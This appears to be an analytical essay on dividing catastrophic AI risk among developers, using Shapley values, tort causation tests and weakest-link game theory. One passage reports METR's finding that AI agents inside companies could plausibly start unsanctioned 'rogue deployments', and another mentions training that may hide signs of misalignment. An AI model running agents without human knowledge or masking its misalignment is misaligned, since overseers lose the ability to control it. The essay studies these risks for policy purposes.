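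Small steps can also accumulate under the weakest-link rule if the baseline moves. Suppose B and C both carry 6%, and each accepts being half a percentage point riskier than the other. B moves to 6.5%, C responds by moving to 7%, and after ten such moves the total is 11%. OpenAI's condition would prevent this, because a company that must stay more protective than its competitor cannot become the riskier of the two. A fixed baseline would also make the drift visible. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, where it compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best models of 2023.

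### The cost of pausing alone

Anthropic argues against pausing alone because the least careful developers would then set the pace. This is different from claiming that a developer adds little risk. The weakest-link rule does not support Anthropic's argument, since C sets the total risk at 6% whether or not A pauses. Under the any-failure rule, A's departure would lower the total by 0.92 percentage points.

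In a race with a single winner, a developer's participation can lower the total risk. In the earlier example, A won with probability 20%, B with 30% and C with 50%, and the total risk was 3.8%. If A drops out and the other two split its 20% in proportion to their own chances, the total rises to 4.5%. A's leave-one-out share is therefore −0.7 percentage points, meaning the risk is lower with A in the race.

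The same model limits what A may do to stay in. If A's own risk is p% and it wins with probability w, the total in percent is:

R = 4.5 − w(4.5 − p)

If A relaxes to C's 6%, the total is above 4.5% no matter how likely A is to win, so it would be better for A to leave. A smaller relaxation might help. If A let its risk rise to 2%, the total would fall below 3.8% if A's chance of winning rose above 28%. The argument can therefore justify some loss of caution for a large gain in speed, but not matching the least careful competitor.

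The two defences are in tension. A company that relies on a competitor clause assumes that its own safeguards hardly affect the total risk. If it also says that the world needs it in the race because it might win, its safeguards matter a great deal. Anthropic can partly escape this tension because it also says that a developer that falls behind would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about the company, which includes its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". How much useful safety work requires a place at the front is an empirical question, and we can't settle it with any of the three combination rules.

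Recent pauses show that leading companies can stop briefly without waiting for their rivals. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks substantial, because often only a few months separate the leading US companies. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. These pauses were too short to test what happens when a careful developer stops long enough to lose its position.

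A pause may also have a benefit that the formulas omit. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted governments to act. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept, and they agree that the collective action problem is real. They add that Anthropic should, by its own logic, press harder for regulation. Mathur reports that Amodei has since called for laws that would let regulators block the training of models with unacceptable risks.

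A developer can therefore reasonably refuse to promise an unconditional pause, at least where one winner takes all. Weakening existing safeguards is much harder to justify, because it requires confidence about a competitor's risk that developers rarely have, and it makes the total risk harder to reduce later.

### When several causes were each enough

A company that relaxed its safeguards because a competitor had done so might have to defend that choice in court, where it would naturally argue that the harm would have happened anyway. That defence relies on what lawyers call the but-for test, which requires an indispensable cause, and the poisoned river had none. The test is a leave-one-out calculation because, as Ferey and Dehez point out, it counts only what a party adds to everyone else's actions.

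They go through several cases in which it gives strange results:

- **Two fires.** Two campers each carelessly start a fire. The fires merge and destroy a lodge that either would have destroyed alone.
- **Parked car.** Three people lean on a car at the top of a mountain. Any two of them are enough to push it over the edge.
- **Bridge.** A bridge collapses under 16 units of weight. A train weighs 10, and three wrongdoers have left loads of 6, 3 and 3 on the bridge.
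- **Fish pond.** A pond becomes lethal above 75 units of poison. One firm releases 50 units and two others release 30 each.

The table gives the share of the damage that each party would bear, in the order listed.

| Case | But-for test | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Two fires | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Parked car | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Bridge | 0, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Fish pond | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

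Either the heaviest load alone or the other two together would have overloaded the bridge, so no one is responsible under the but-for test. In the pond, the fish would have survived without the largest polluter, so that firm is fully responsible under the test, even though it could not have killed them alone. The Shapley value gives the same division of responsibility in both cases.

Many legal scholars prefer the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some sufficient set of acts. Each person leaning on the car counts as a cause, because any two of them would have been enough and one alone would not. The test identifies causes but does not measure how much each contributed. Ferey and Dehez use the Shapley value for that, while Braham and van Hees, in *Degrees of Causation*, favour a version of the Banzhaf index. This index measures voting power by counting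 how often each party is decisive, without considering orders of arrival. In its ordinary form, it would divide the bridge damage 60%, 20% and 20%.

Courts do not let either fire-starter avoid liability by pointing to the other fire. The American *Restatement* treats each act as a cause when several acts were each enough to produce the harm, and extends this to sets of acts that were enough together, such as the pairs leaning on the car. The Principles of European Tort Law, model rules written by legal scholars, also treat each activity as a cause if it alone would have done the whole damage at the same time.

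Williams and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI with an example about asbestos. A worker is exposed at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The but-for test is especially erratic here: if there were only two mines, each would be a necessary cause of the whole disease, but adding three more careless companies makes none of them necessary. The Shapley value instead reduces each company's share from a half to a fifth.

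Liability is harder to divide when contributions are very small. Ferey and Dehez quote an example from the legal scholar Michael Green in which 100 units of asbestos cause lung cancer and 21 defendants each supply 5. No single defendant's share was necessary, because the other 20 supplied 100 units between them. Under the Shapley value, each would pay 1/21 of the damage. Green also considers a case with two defendants, one supplying 100 units and the other 5. The second defendant is a null player, so its Shapley share is zero, although it supplied the same 5 units as each defendant in the first case. The *Restatement* takes no position on cases of this kind and leaves them to the courts.

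An AI company would also have to explain why it relaxed safeguards it had once thought necessary. Williams and colleagues note that if a company recognises a risk and protects against it, then weakens that protection because of a competitor, it can hardly argue later that the harm was unforeseeable.

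## Estimating the inputs and testing the shares

The risk figures for A, B and C are invented. To divide a risk among real developers, an analyst needs an estimate of each developer's risk, evidence of how far their failures would overlap, and a baseline. Nobody appears to have published comparable probabilities of catastrophe for individual developers, so any real shares would depend mostly on judgement.

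### The available evidence

Public comparisons of developers grade their conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine developers on 37 indicators. Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), and Mistral scored lowest, with an F (0.33). On existential safety, no developer scored above a D+, and six of the nine failed.

These grades can't be used as probabilities. Mistral's score is an eighth of Anthropic's, but its chance of causing a catastrophe could be lower if its models are much less capable. The rankings also change quickly. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh between editions, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

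Better-informed outsiders have avoided comparing developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how these companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. METR reached this conclusion for the four companies together, gave no probability, and says it tried not to invite comparisons between them.

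Developers mostly state their own risk assessments in words rather than numbers, and outsiders dispute some of them. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion. Even if it had, "very low" could mean 1% or 0.01%, and A's share depends heavily on which figure is used.

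The best evidence on overlap is still the tendency of different models to make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. Experts could supply rough figures if analysts choose the question carefully. If an analyst asks how likely C is to cause a catastrophe in a year when A does, the answer can range from 6%, if their failures are independent, to 100%, if they overlap completely, which gives experts a wide scale to work with. If the analyst asks instead how likely A is to cause one in a year when C does, the range is only 1% to 17%, and an answer of 50% would contradict the individual risks.

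The baseline is partly a choice, but a due-care baseline also requires estimating the risk that careful developers would still pose. Baselines were easier to define in two studies that compute Shapley values for AI risk, because neither study divides risk among developers.

### Dividing cyber risk among its causes

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI adds to the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. The baseline is attackers who use little or no AI. Each of the paper's nine models calculates expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

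They took baseline values from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They then needed estimates of how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to give estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The experts gave estimates, discussed them, and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts.

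The Shapley value divides the increase in risk among the four factors. Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues work with the logarithm of the risk, which turns multiplication into addition. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, makes each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed, and changes nothing else, so the expected loss triples. The number of attackers accounts for log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63% of the increase, and the success rate for the other 37%. These shares are the same whatever order the factors change in, so the Shapley value's usual averaging over orders is unnecessary.

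With the best AI of autumn 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The factor that contributed most varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Some factors had negative shares, which would mean that AI hindered the attackers. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who said that AI tools could get in a skilled attacker's way but also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline data. Such ranges can lower an average even if AI does not hinder attackers.

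The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison of human and simulated experts. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these inputs, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

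To divide the same losses among developers, an analyst would treat the developers as players and define a coalition's value as the extra yearly loss if attackers could use only its members' models. The analyst would need to know which models attackers use, how often safeguards stop them, and where they go after a refusal. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, but they suggest adding a factor for the chance of getting past safeguards, and that factor could differ by developer. The logarithm would no longer simplify the calculation, because losses from different developers' models add up or overlap instead of multiplying.

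### Dividing a simulated crisis among single actions

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) divided risk among much smaller units. They ran three simulations of AI agents: an economy with 10 agents that work and spend, a stock market with 10 traders, and a social network with 20 users. For each of five language models, they collected five runs per simulation that ended in an extreme event, such as violent swings in inflation or sharply polarised opinions.

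Tang and colleagues treat every action by every agent at every step as a separate player. To find the risk of a set of actions, they keep those actions, replace all the others with safe ones chosen by experts, and run the simulation again. The safe action is to work and spend at a fixed moderate rate in the economy, to hold one's stocks in the market, and to do nothing on the social network. They can then add up the actions' shares of the risk by agent, by time or by type of behaviour.

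A minority of agents usually accounted for much of the risk. In the simulated economy, most of the risk had typically built up by the halfway point of the run, whereas in the other two simulations it usually appeared shortly before the event.

Tang and colleagues tested the shares by replacing the actions that had the largest shares of the risk. With GPT-4o mini, replacing the top ten actions lowered the final risk by 45% in the economy and 60% in the market, while replacing ten random actions lowered it by 8% and 1%. The method also outperformed the alternatives in most other settings, but with Qwen-Plus in the economy, replacing the top three actions raised the risk by 32%.

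This kind of test can't fully confirm or refute a Shapley share, because the share is an average over many situations and the test covers only one. For example, C's weakest-link share is 4.83 points, but removing C lowers the total by 4.

To apply the method to developers, researchers would put agents built on A's, B's and C's models into the same simulation and replace all of one developer's agents at once. Three developers would require only eight kinds of run. *MACIE* comes closer to this because its players are whole agents. Adding up the shares of each developer's individual actions would usually give a different answer, just as counting A's three systems separately raised its share from 0.33 to 0.60. A bigger difficulty is that we can infer little about the probability of a real catastrophe from a simulated market crash.

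### Asking experts who is responsible

Another approach is to ask experts directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

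The experts rated how responsible seven types of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Saeri and colleagues counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. Developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Members of the public affected by AI mostly had medians of 2 or 3, though the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

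These ratings can't replace the shares of A, B and C, since the experts rated general-purpose developers as a class. The ratings also don't divide responsibility, because two actors can both be "primarily responsible" for the same risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings did not separate what an actor ought to do, what it can do and how far it causes the harm. A follow-up study could ask experts to distribute 100 points among named companies, once for causation and once for the duty to act. More data might not bring agreement, since Saeri and colleagues found that disagreement about responsibility was largely about values.

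The surveyed experts also estimated the risk for the world as a whole. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% over five years, or about 4.7% a year, if companies and governments add no further safeguards. Their definition of catastrophe included any loss above $100 billion, so it covers far more than harms that fall on everyone, and experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. An estimate of the total is still a useful check on the estimates for individual developers. If those imply a total of 30% a year for the same harm, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

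### When one developer's risk is uncertain

Analysts often replace an uncertain figure with its average, which can give the wrong total under the weakest-link rule. Suppose A's risk is still 1% and B's is 2%, but C's is equally likely to be 6% or 1%. Using C's average gives a total of 3.5%. But the total is 6% if C's risk is 6%, and 2% if C's risk is 1%, because B is then the most dangerous developer. The expected total is therefore 4%.

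The shares need the same treatment. The analyst divides the risk separately in each case and then averages the results.

| C's risk | Total | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6.00 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 4.83 |
| 1% | 2.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Average of the two cases | 4.00 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 2.58 |
| C's average of 3.5% used throughout | 3.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 2.33 |

B's share rises from 0.83 to 1.08 points without any new information about B, because there is now an even chance that B sets the total. Additivity justifies this averaging.

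Under the any-failure rule, C's average risk is enough to calculate the total of 6.38%, because each extra point of risk at C adds the same amount to it. The average may not be enough if the same unknown fact affects several developers' risks.

C accounts for 81% of the total if its true risk is 6% and 17% if its true risk is 1%, so its average share of 2.58 points matches neither case. A regulator should see C's share in both cases, since finding out which is right may be more useful than a better formula.

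### Testing whether the shares hold

An analyst can test a set of shares in five steps:

1. Before computing anything, write down which rules, baselines and ranges of risk are plausible, and how reliably a ranking must hold before anyone publishes it.
2. Recompute the shares under each plausible combination rule, including any harm that needs two developers' models.
3. Repeat this for each baseline.
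4. Vary the individual risks, separately and together. Where several experts supplied estimates, use one expert's whole set at a time, as Murray and colleagues do, because an expert who is pessimistic about A is probably pessimistic about C too.
5. Publish the range of each share, and withhold any ranking that fails the standard set at the start.

The table applies some of these tests to the running example, assuming each individual risk could be half or twice its estimate. Shares are in percentage points.

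| Test | A | B | C | C's proportion | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, original figures | 0.33 | 0.83 | 4.83 | 81% | C, B, A |
| Any-failure | 0.96 | 1.93 | 5.91 | 67% | C, B, A |
| Weakest-link, due-care baseline | 0.17 | 0.67 | 4.67 | 85% | C, B, A |
| Any-failure, plus the attack that needs A's and C's models | 2.34 | 1.91 | 7.29 | 63% | C, A, B |
| Weakest-link, A at 2% and B at 1% | 0.83 | 0.33 | 4.83 | 81% | C, A, B |
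| Weakest-link, B at 4% and C at 3% | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 33% | B, C, A |

C's proportion ranges from 33% to 85%, so publishing "81%" alone would be misleading. The order of A and B changes in two of the six tests, so the analyst should not rank them. C comes first in every test but the last, where B's risk is double its estimate and C's is half its estimate. If equally risky firms would replace any developer that left, all the shares are zero and there is no ranking.

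Suppose the errors in the developers' risk estimates are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with each true risk within a factor of two of its estimate about two thirds of the time. Then C is more dangerous than B in 87% of random draws, and B is more dangerous than A in 76%. An analyst who required 90% would publish neither comparison.

Errors that multiply every developer's risk by the same factor distort the division less. If all three risks are twice as high as estimated, the amount of risk assigned to each developer under the weakest-link model doubles, but C still has 81% of the total. Experts whose estimates of AI risk differ tenfold could therefore agree on how to divide it. Asking them how many times riskier C is than B may be more productive than asking for the probability that C causes a catastrophe.

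### Larger numbers of developers

Each additional developer doubles the number of coalitions. The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index form 512, and twenty would form more than a million. No panel of experts could judge that many separately, but a combination rule can compute every coalition's risk from far fewer inputs. Nine developers have nine individual risks and 36 pairs whose failures might overlap, so each expert would give 45 estimates if the analyst ignored overlaps among three or more. Murray and colleagues needed 50 from each expert for their ransomware scenario, and they describe such studies as taking weeks or months.

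Computing time becomes a problem when each coalition needs its own simulation. A typical run of Tang and colleagues' economy contains about 340 actions, which form too many coalitions for any computer to simulate. They instead average what each action adds across 1,000 random orders. In a test with 20 actions, shares estimated from 1,000 orders typically had a similarity above 0.99 to the exact shares, where 1 means identical proportions. A full-sized run still needs about 340,000 simulations with this method.

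For developers, sampling error would be very small. With 1,000 random orders, the estimate of C's weakest-link share would usually be within 0.06 points of the true 4.83, but doubling C's risk would raise its share by 6 points.

### Reasons to misreport

If shares determine payments or reputations, developers have reasons to distort the inputs. Suppose C reports its 6% risk as 3%, and everyone believes it. The published total falls from 6% to 3%, and C's weakest-link share falls from 4.83 to 1.83 percentage points. A's and B's shares don't rise, so they have no reason to complain. If B reports its 2% risk as 1%, its share falls by half a point and C's rises by the same amount, so C has a reason to check B's figure.

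C also gains if people overestimate B's risk, because C's share falls as B's rises. Developers have a similar incentive to argue for whatever degree of overlap lowers their payment. If they pay for each point of risk, C prefers the weakest-link rule, which gives it 4.83 points instead of 5.91. If they divide a fund of fixed size, C prefers the any-failure rule, which lowers its proportion from 81% to 67%.

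Outside assessors depend on the companies they assess. Companies in METR's pilot could withdraw without an announcement and could have non-public information about themselves removed. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the process, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

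Standard disclosures would make misreporting harder. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with it to produce evidence about internal incidents, whether their AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their own research. It also covers whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment. If so, a developer could report few incidents in good faith and still be wrong about its risk.

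A regulator could also assume the worst plausible figure for any developer that refuses to provide evidence. If outsiders put C's risk between 3% and 12% and C provided no evidence, the regulator would use 12%, which gives C a weakest-link share of 10.83 points. C could reduce that share by 6 points by showing that its risk was 6%, as long as someone independent could check the evidence.

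## Predicting behaviour when the least careful developer sets the risk

The shares calculated so far take each developer's practices as given. But A and B may not keep taking more care than C if C's 6% sets the total risk whatever they do. Predicting their choices calls for non-cooperative game theory.

### The dikes of Anarchia

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) introduced the weakest-link rule to economics with an imaginary circular island called Anarchia. Each citizen owns a wedge of land that runs from the centre to the sea. There is no government, so each citizen decides how high to build the dike on their own stretch of coast. A storm that gets over the lowest dike floods the whole island.

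Flood protection here is a public good, meaning everybody benefits from it, whoever provides it. Economists usually expect people to provide too little of it because each leaves the work to others. Hirshleifer argued that the shortfall is much smaller under the weakest-link rule, where citizens who neglect their dikes flood their own land too. This could explain why people act so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

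Brooks argues in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a citizen in the story could build a dike around their whole plot, including the sides that face the neighbours, and stay dry while everyone else floods. The weakest-link rule therefore holds only where people cannot protect themselves separately. A developer cannot protect itself separately from a catastrophe that harms everyone, but its own safeguards do protect it from smaller troubles, such as lawsuits from its users.

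### Why any common level of care is stable

Economists study this problem with the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses an effort level e, and player i receives:

uᵢ = a × min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) − b × eᵢ + c, where a > b > 0

The lowest effort in the group determines the benefit, but each player's payoff includes a deduction for their own effort. The constant c only keeps the payoffs positive.

Suppose all players choose the same level. A player who goes one level higher pays b more and gains nothing, because the minimum stays the same. A player who goes one level lower saves b but loses the larger amount a. Nobody gains by changing level, so every common level, from the lowest to the highest, is a Nash equilibrium. Unequal levels are not stable, because anyone above the minimum could save money by dropping to it.

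All the players in the minimum-effort game prefer the equilibrium with the highest effort, and each developer wants to be careful as long as it is confident that the others will be. In the earlier game, two developers each refused to pay 3 for a safety measure that saved them 2, and they would have refused even if they trusted each other completely.

The running example is not an equilibrium of this game. If safety costs money and its only benefit is a lower shared risk, A and B gain nothing from spending money to stay below C's 6%, so they should relax to that level. If they don't, they must have other reasons to be careful or believe that their own failures add to the total risk.

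### Which developer sets the level

Developers differ in what safety costs them and in how much they would lose. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out what happens then, with teams of programmers and system administrators in mind. Player i receives:

P(min(x₁, …, xₙ)) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Here P is the probability that the system works, vᵢ is the value of a working system to player i, and cᵢ is player i's cost per unit of effort xᵢ. Every player has an effort level beyond which more effort is not worth its cost, even if all the others match it. The player with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost reaches this level first, and no other player has a reason to go further alone.

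Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of our three developers $100 billion. To cut its own risk by a hundredth of its current level, A must spend $10 million, B $20 million and C $60 million. If all three made this cut from a common risk of 6%, the shared risk would fall by 0.06 percentage points, which is worth $60 million to each. That only just covers C's cost, so C won't reduce its risk below 6%. A would reduce its risk to 1% and B to 2%, but only if the others did the same. Any common risk of 6% or more is therefore an equilibrium, and the best one is 6%.

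The three developers as a group would do best with a risk of 3%. At that level, cutting the risk by a hundredth is worth $30 million to each of them, or $90 million in total, which equals their total cost of making the cut. C's reluctance makes the risk twice what is best for the group, and this calculation leaves out losses to the rest of the world. If all the developers had the same costs and losses, the best equilibrium would also be the best outcome for the group.

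Larger groups do worse in this model if their members differ. Varian imagines drawing each player's cost of effort at random. The more players there are, the more likely it is that one of them has a very high cost, and that player sets the level of effort for the rest.

Liability can close the gap if the law takes the right form. Varian shows that a negligence rule works better than making one developer compensate the others for any catastrophe. Guaranteed compensation would give the others little reason to be careful, and under the weakest-link rule their carelessness would be enough to keep the risk high. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a standard of due care, and a developer that falls short of it pays for the others' losses. With a standard of 3%, C at 6% would face $300 billion of losses instead of $100 billion, so the next cut would be worth $180 million to it and still cost $60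 million. C would keep improving until it met the standard. This assumes that courts would still function after the catastrophe and that C could pay.

The theory also needs a way to predict which of the many equilibria will occur. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, placed the outcome at the highest level that every player is willing to match. Varian gives a reason to expect this when players move in turn and can see earlier choices. The first player knows that the next will match any level up to its own limit, so the first has no reason to start below that limit. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reported that experiments with players who moved in turn strongly supported Hirshleifer's predictions. Evidence from games in which everyone moves at once is much less supportive.

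### What happened in the laboratory

The best-known test is a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes it in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University played the minimum-effort game for ten rounds. In each round, every student chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, then learned only the lowest number in the group. In the formula above, a was 20 cents, b was 10 cents and c was 60 cents. The table shows some of the resulting payoffs for one round.

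| Own choice | Group minimum 7 | Group minimum 4 | Group minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

If everyone chose 7, everyone would earn the most the game could pay. Choices varied widely in the first round, then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of the students were choosing 1, the most common choice in every group.

Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. Some of the groups went on to play a version in which effort was free, and 84% of the students chose 7 in the first round, rising to 96% by the fifth. When the experimenters brought back the cost of effort, the same students' choices collapsed again despite their recent near-perfect cooperation, and 84% of them were choosing 1 within five rounds.

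Pairs behaved differently with the same payoffs. When two students stayed together, 90% of choices reached 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs after each round, choices showed no clear trend. A student in a fixed pair can take a small loss by choosing a high number to show the partner what to expect, and then benefit if the partner follows.

Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains a player 60 cents if everybody else chooses 7, and loses 60 cents if anybody else chooses 1. If those are the only two choices people make, 7 is worthwhile only when there's at least an even chance that all the others choose it. The confidence this requires in each other player rises with the size of the group. It is 50% in a pair, 71% with three players and 95% with fifteen. Three AI developers would be closer to the pair than to the group of fifteen, but nine would need 92%.

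Crawford explains the decline as a process of adjustment. Once one player in a large group chooses low effort, high effort pays everyone else less than low effort, so the best outcome cannot survive even one mistake. In a related experiment, payoffs depended on the group's median choice instead of its minimum, so one careless person could not drag the rest down, and groups of nine settled at their starting median. Devetag and Ortmann point out in *When and Why?* that the penalties for deviating also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the median. In the minimum game, the penalty grew evenly with each step away from the group's minimum. In the median game, it was smaller for a single step but rose so steeply that the largest deviations lost money.

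### What restores high effort

Several other laboratories have replicated the collapse, with groups as small as six. Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude from their survey that such failures are probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. They base this on the many ways experimenters have found to prevent the failures, most of which make the game more like ordinary life.

Some remedies change the payoffs. Players do better when effort costs less, or when the best outcome pays much more than the safe one. Longer games with lower stakes per round can also help, because players then lose less by trying high effort in any one round, but the evidence for this is mixed. Berninghaus and Ehrhart found in 1998 that players at the group's minimum were more likely to raise their effort when they had more rounds ahead of them. In *Do we all coordinate in the long run*, however, players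 above the minimum tended to lower their effort to it regardless of the stakes or the number of rounds.

Talking often helps players coordinate, even when messages are free to send. In one experiment in Devetag and Ortmann's survey, players could tell each other which number they intended to choose, and this helped them to start high and stay there. AI developers can also talk to each other, but a promise to keep catastrophic risk at 1% is less clear than a student's choice of number, and outsiders can hardly check it.

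Groups can also build trust by growing slowly. The economist Roberto Weber started with small groups that had learned to cooperate, then added players who knew the group's history. Groups of up to nine stayed above the lowest effort level, though they rarely reached full effort.

The most complete success came from letting players choose their partners. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) ran groups of 8 and 24 for 30 rounds. When groups were fixed, those of 8 sometimes reached the best outcome, but those of 24 never did. When players could choose partners, two players interacted only if both agreed, and each player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among their own partners. The payoff also grew with the number of partners, so excluding someone was costly. Careful players excluded careless ones in the early rounds, and the careless ones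 raised their effort to get back in. Soon all players chose the highest effort level, 7, and interacted with everyone else. They earned between 40% and 60% more than players in fixed groups.

In that experiment, exclusion both punished careless players and protected careful players from them. Among AI developers, it could only punish. A and B can refuse to share research or customers with C, and governments could restrict C's access to computer chips, but a catastrophe at C would still affect everyone. Nobody knows whether punishment alone would have been enough in the experiment.

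A voluntary agreement can also raise effort. In *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025), players in groups of eight could announce that they wanted to join an institution, then had to confirm after seeing how many others wanted to join. If everyone confirmed, each member proposed an effort level and all members were automatically held to the lowest proposal, so no member could end up making more effort than another. The institutions formed, stopped the decline in effort and raised it, but they did not achieve the best outcome.

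Such an agreement would suit developers that fear being undercut, but it can't make a reluctant developer more careful. In the example with costs, C would propose a risk of 6%, and the agreement would adopt it. This would keep the risk from rising above 6%, but reaching the 3% that suits the group as a whole would require a fine, a law or a payment to C.

### A prize for loosening restraint

In all these games, the only reason to be careless is to save effort. AI developers have another reason, because a system with fewer restrictions may also be more useful and win more of the market. Polborn adds this motive to the weakest-link rule. Each of n developers chooses how much independence, x, to allow its system. A catastrophe occurs if the highest x passes the unknown threshold described earlier, and F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies below x. If there is no catastrophe, the developers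 compete for a prize, and a higher x gives a better chance of winning. Developer i's expected payoff is:

Uᵢ = [1 − F(xₘₐₓ)] × [xᵢᵅ / (x₁ᵅ + … + xₙᵅ)] × πᵢ − F(xₘₐₓ)

The first bracket is the chance that no catastrophe occurs, and the second is i's chance of winning. A catastrophe counts as −1 and losing the contest safely counts as 0, so the value of the prize, πᵢ, is measured relative to the loss from a catastrophe. The exponent α sets how decisive an advantage is. If α is near zero, all developers have about the same chance of winning, and if it is very large, the least restrained developer almost always wins.

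Polborn illustrates π with the Manhattan Project. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, at first thought it better to let the Nazis win than to risk igniting the atmosphere and ending humanity. For someone with that view, π is zero, and no chance of victory justifies any extra risk. Compton later accepted a risk of about three in a million.

**All developers choose the same level.** A developer below the highest x can loosen its restrictions up to that level and improve its chance of winning without changing the total risk, because only the highest x matters. Suppose risk rises in proportion to x, α is 3, and the risks for A, B and C are 1%, 2% and 6%. If there were no catastrophe, A would win 0.4% of the time. If A relaxed to C's level, it would win 49% of the time, and the total risk would still be 6%. B has the same incentive, so all three end up at C's level, however much A and B fear a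 catastrophe.

Only the most eager developer, the one with the highest π, determines which levels are stable. Once all the levels are equal, a developer can only be tempted to raise its own. If any one of the three developers goes from 6% to 7%, its chance of both surviving and winning rises by 9.8 percentage points, while the risk rises by 1 point. A developer gains from this step only if its π is above about 0.10, since 9.8 × 0.10 is roughly 1. If the developer with the highest π would not gain from a step, no other developer would.

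One eager developer can greatly increase the risk for everybody. If all three developers had a π of 0.05, the lowest stable risk would be 3.2%. If only C's π were raised to 0.2, the lowest stable risk would be 11.1% for everybody, and making A and B more cautious would not reduce it.

As in the minimum-effort game, there are many equilibria, always including the worst one, in which every developer removes all restrictions. If everyone else has removed theirs, a developer that keeps some does not lower the risk and only hurts its own chances of winning the prize. Polborn also proves that when α is large enough, the worst equilibrium is the only one, even if the prize is worth very little compared with the loss.

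### Whether two competitors are the most dangerous number

A single developer in this model would win without taking any risk, so it would choose a completely safe level. Adding a second developer creates danger, but Polborn concludes that, as long as no π is above 1, further competitors make the best equilibrium safer or leave it unchanged, so two is the worst number of developers.

The argument compares the gain from a small step upwards with its cost. A common level can be stable only if:

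α × (n − 1)π / (n(n + π)) ≤ ε(x)

Here π is the highest value among the developers, and ε(x) is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1%. The left side measures the pressure to loosen restrictions, which falls as n grows because a small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest. A catastrophe is just as bad for a developer however many others it harms.

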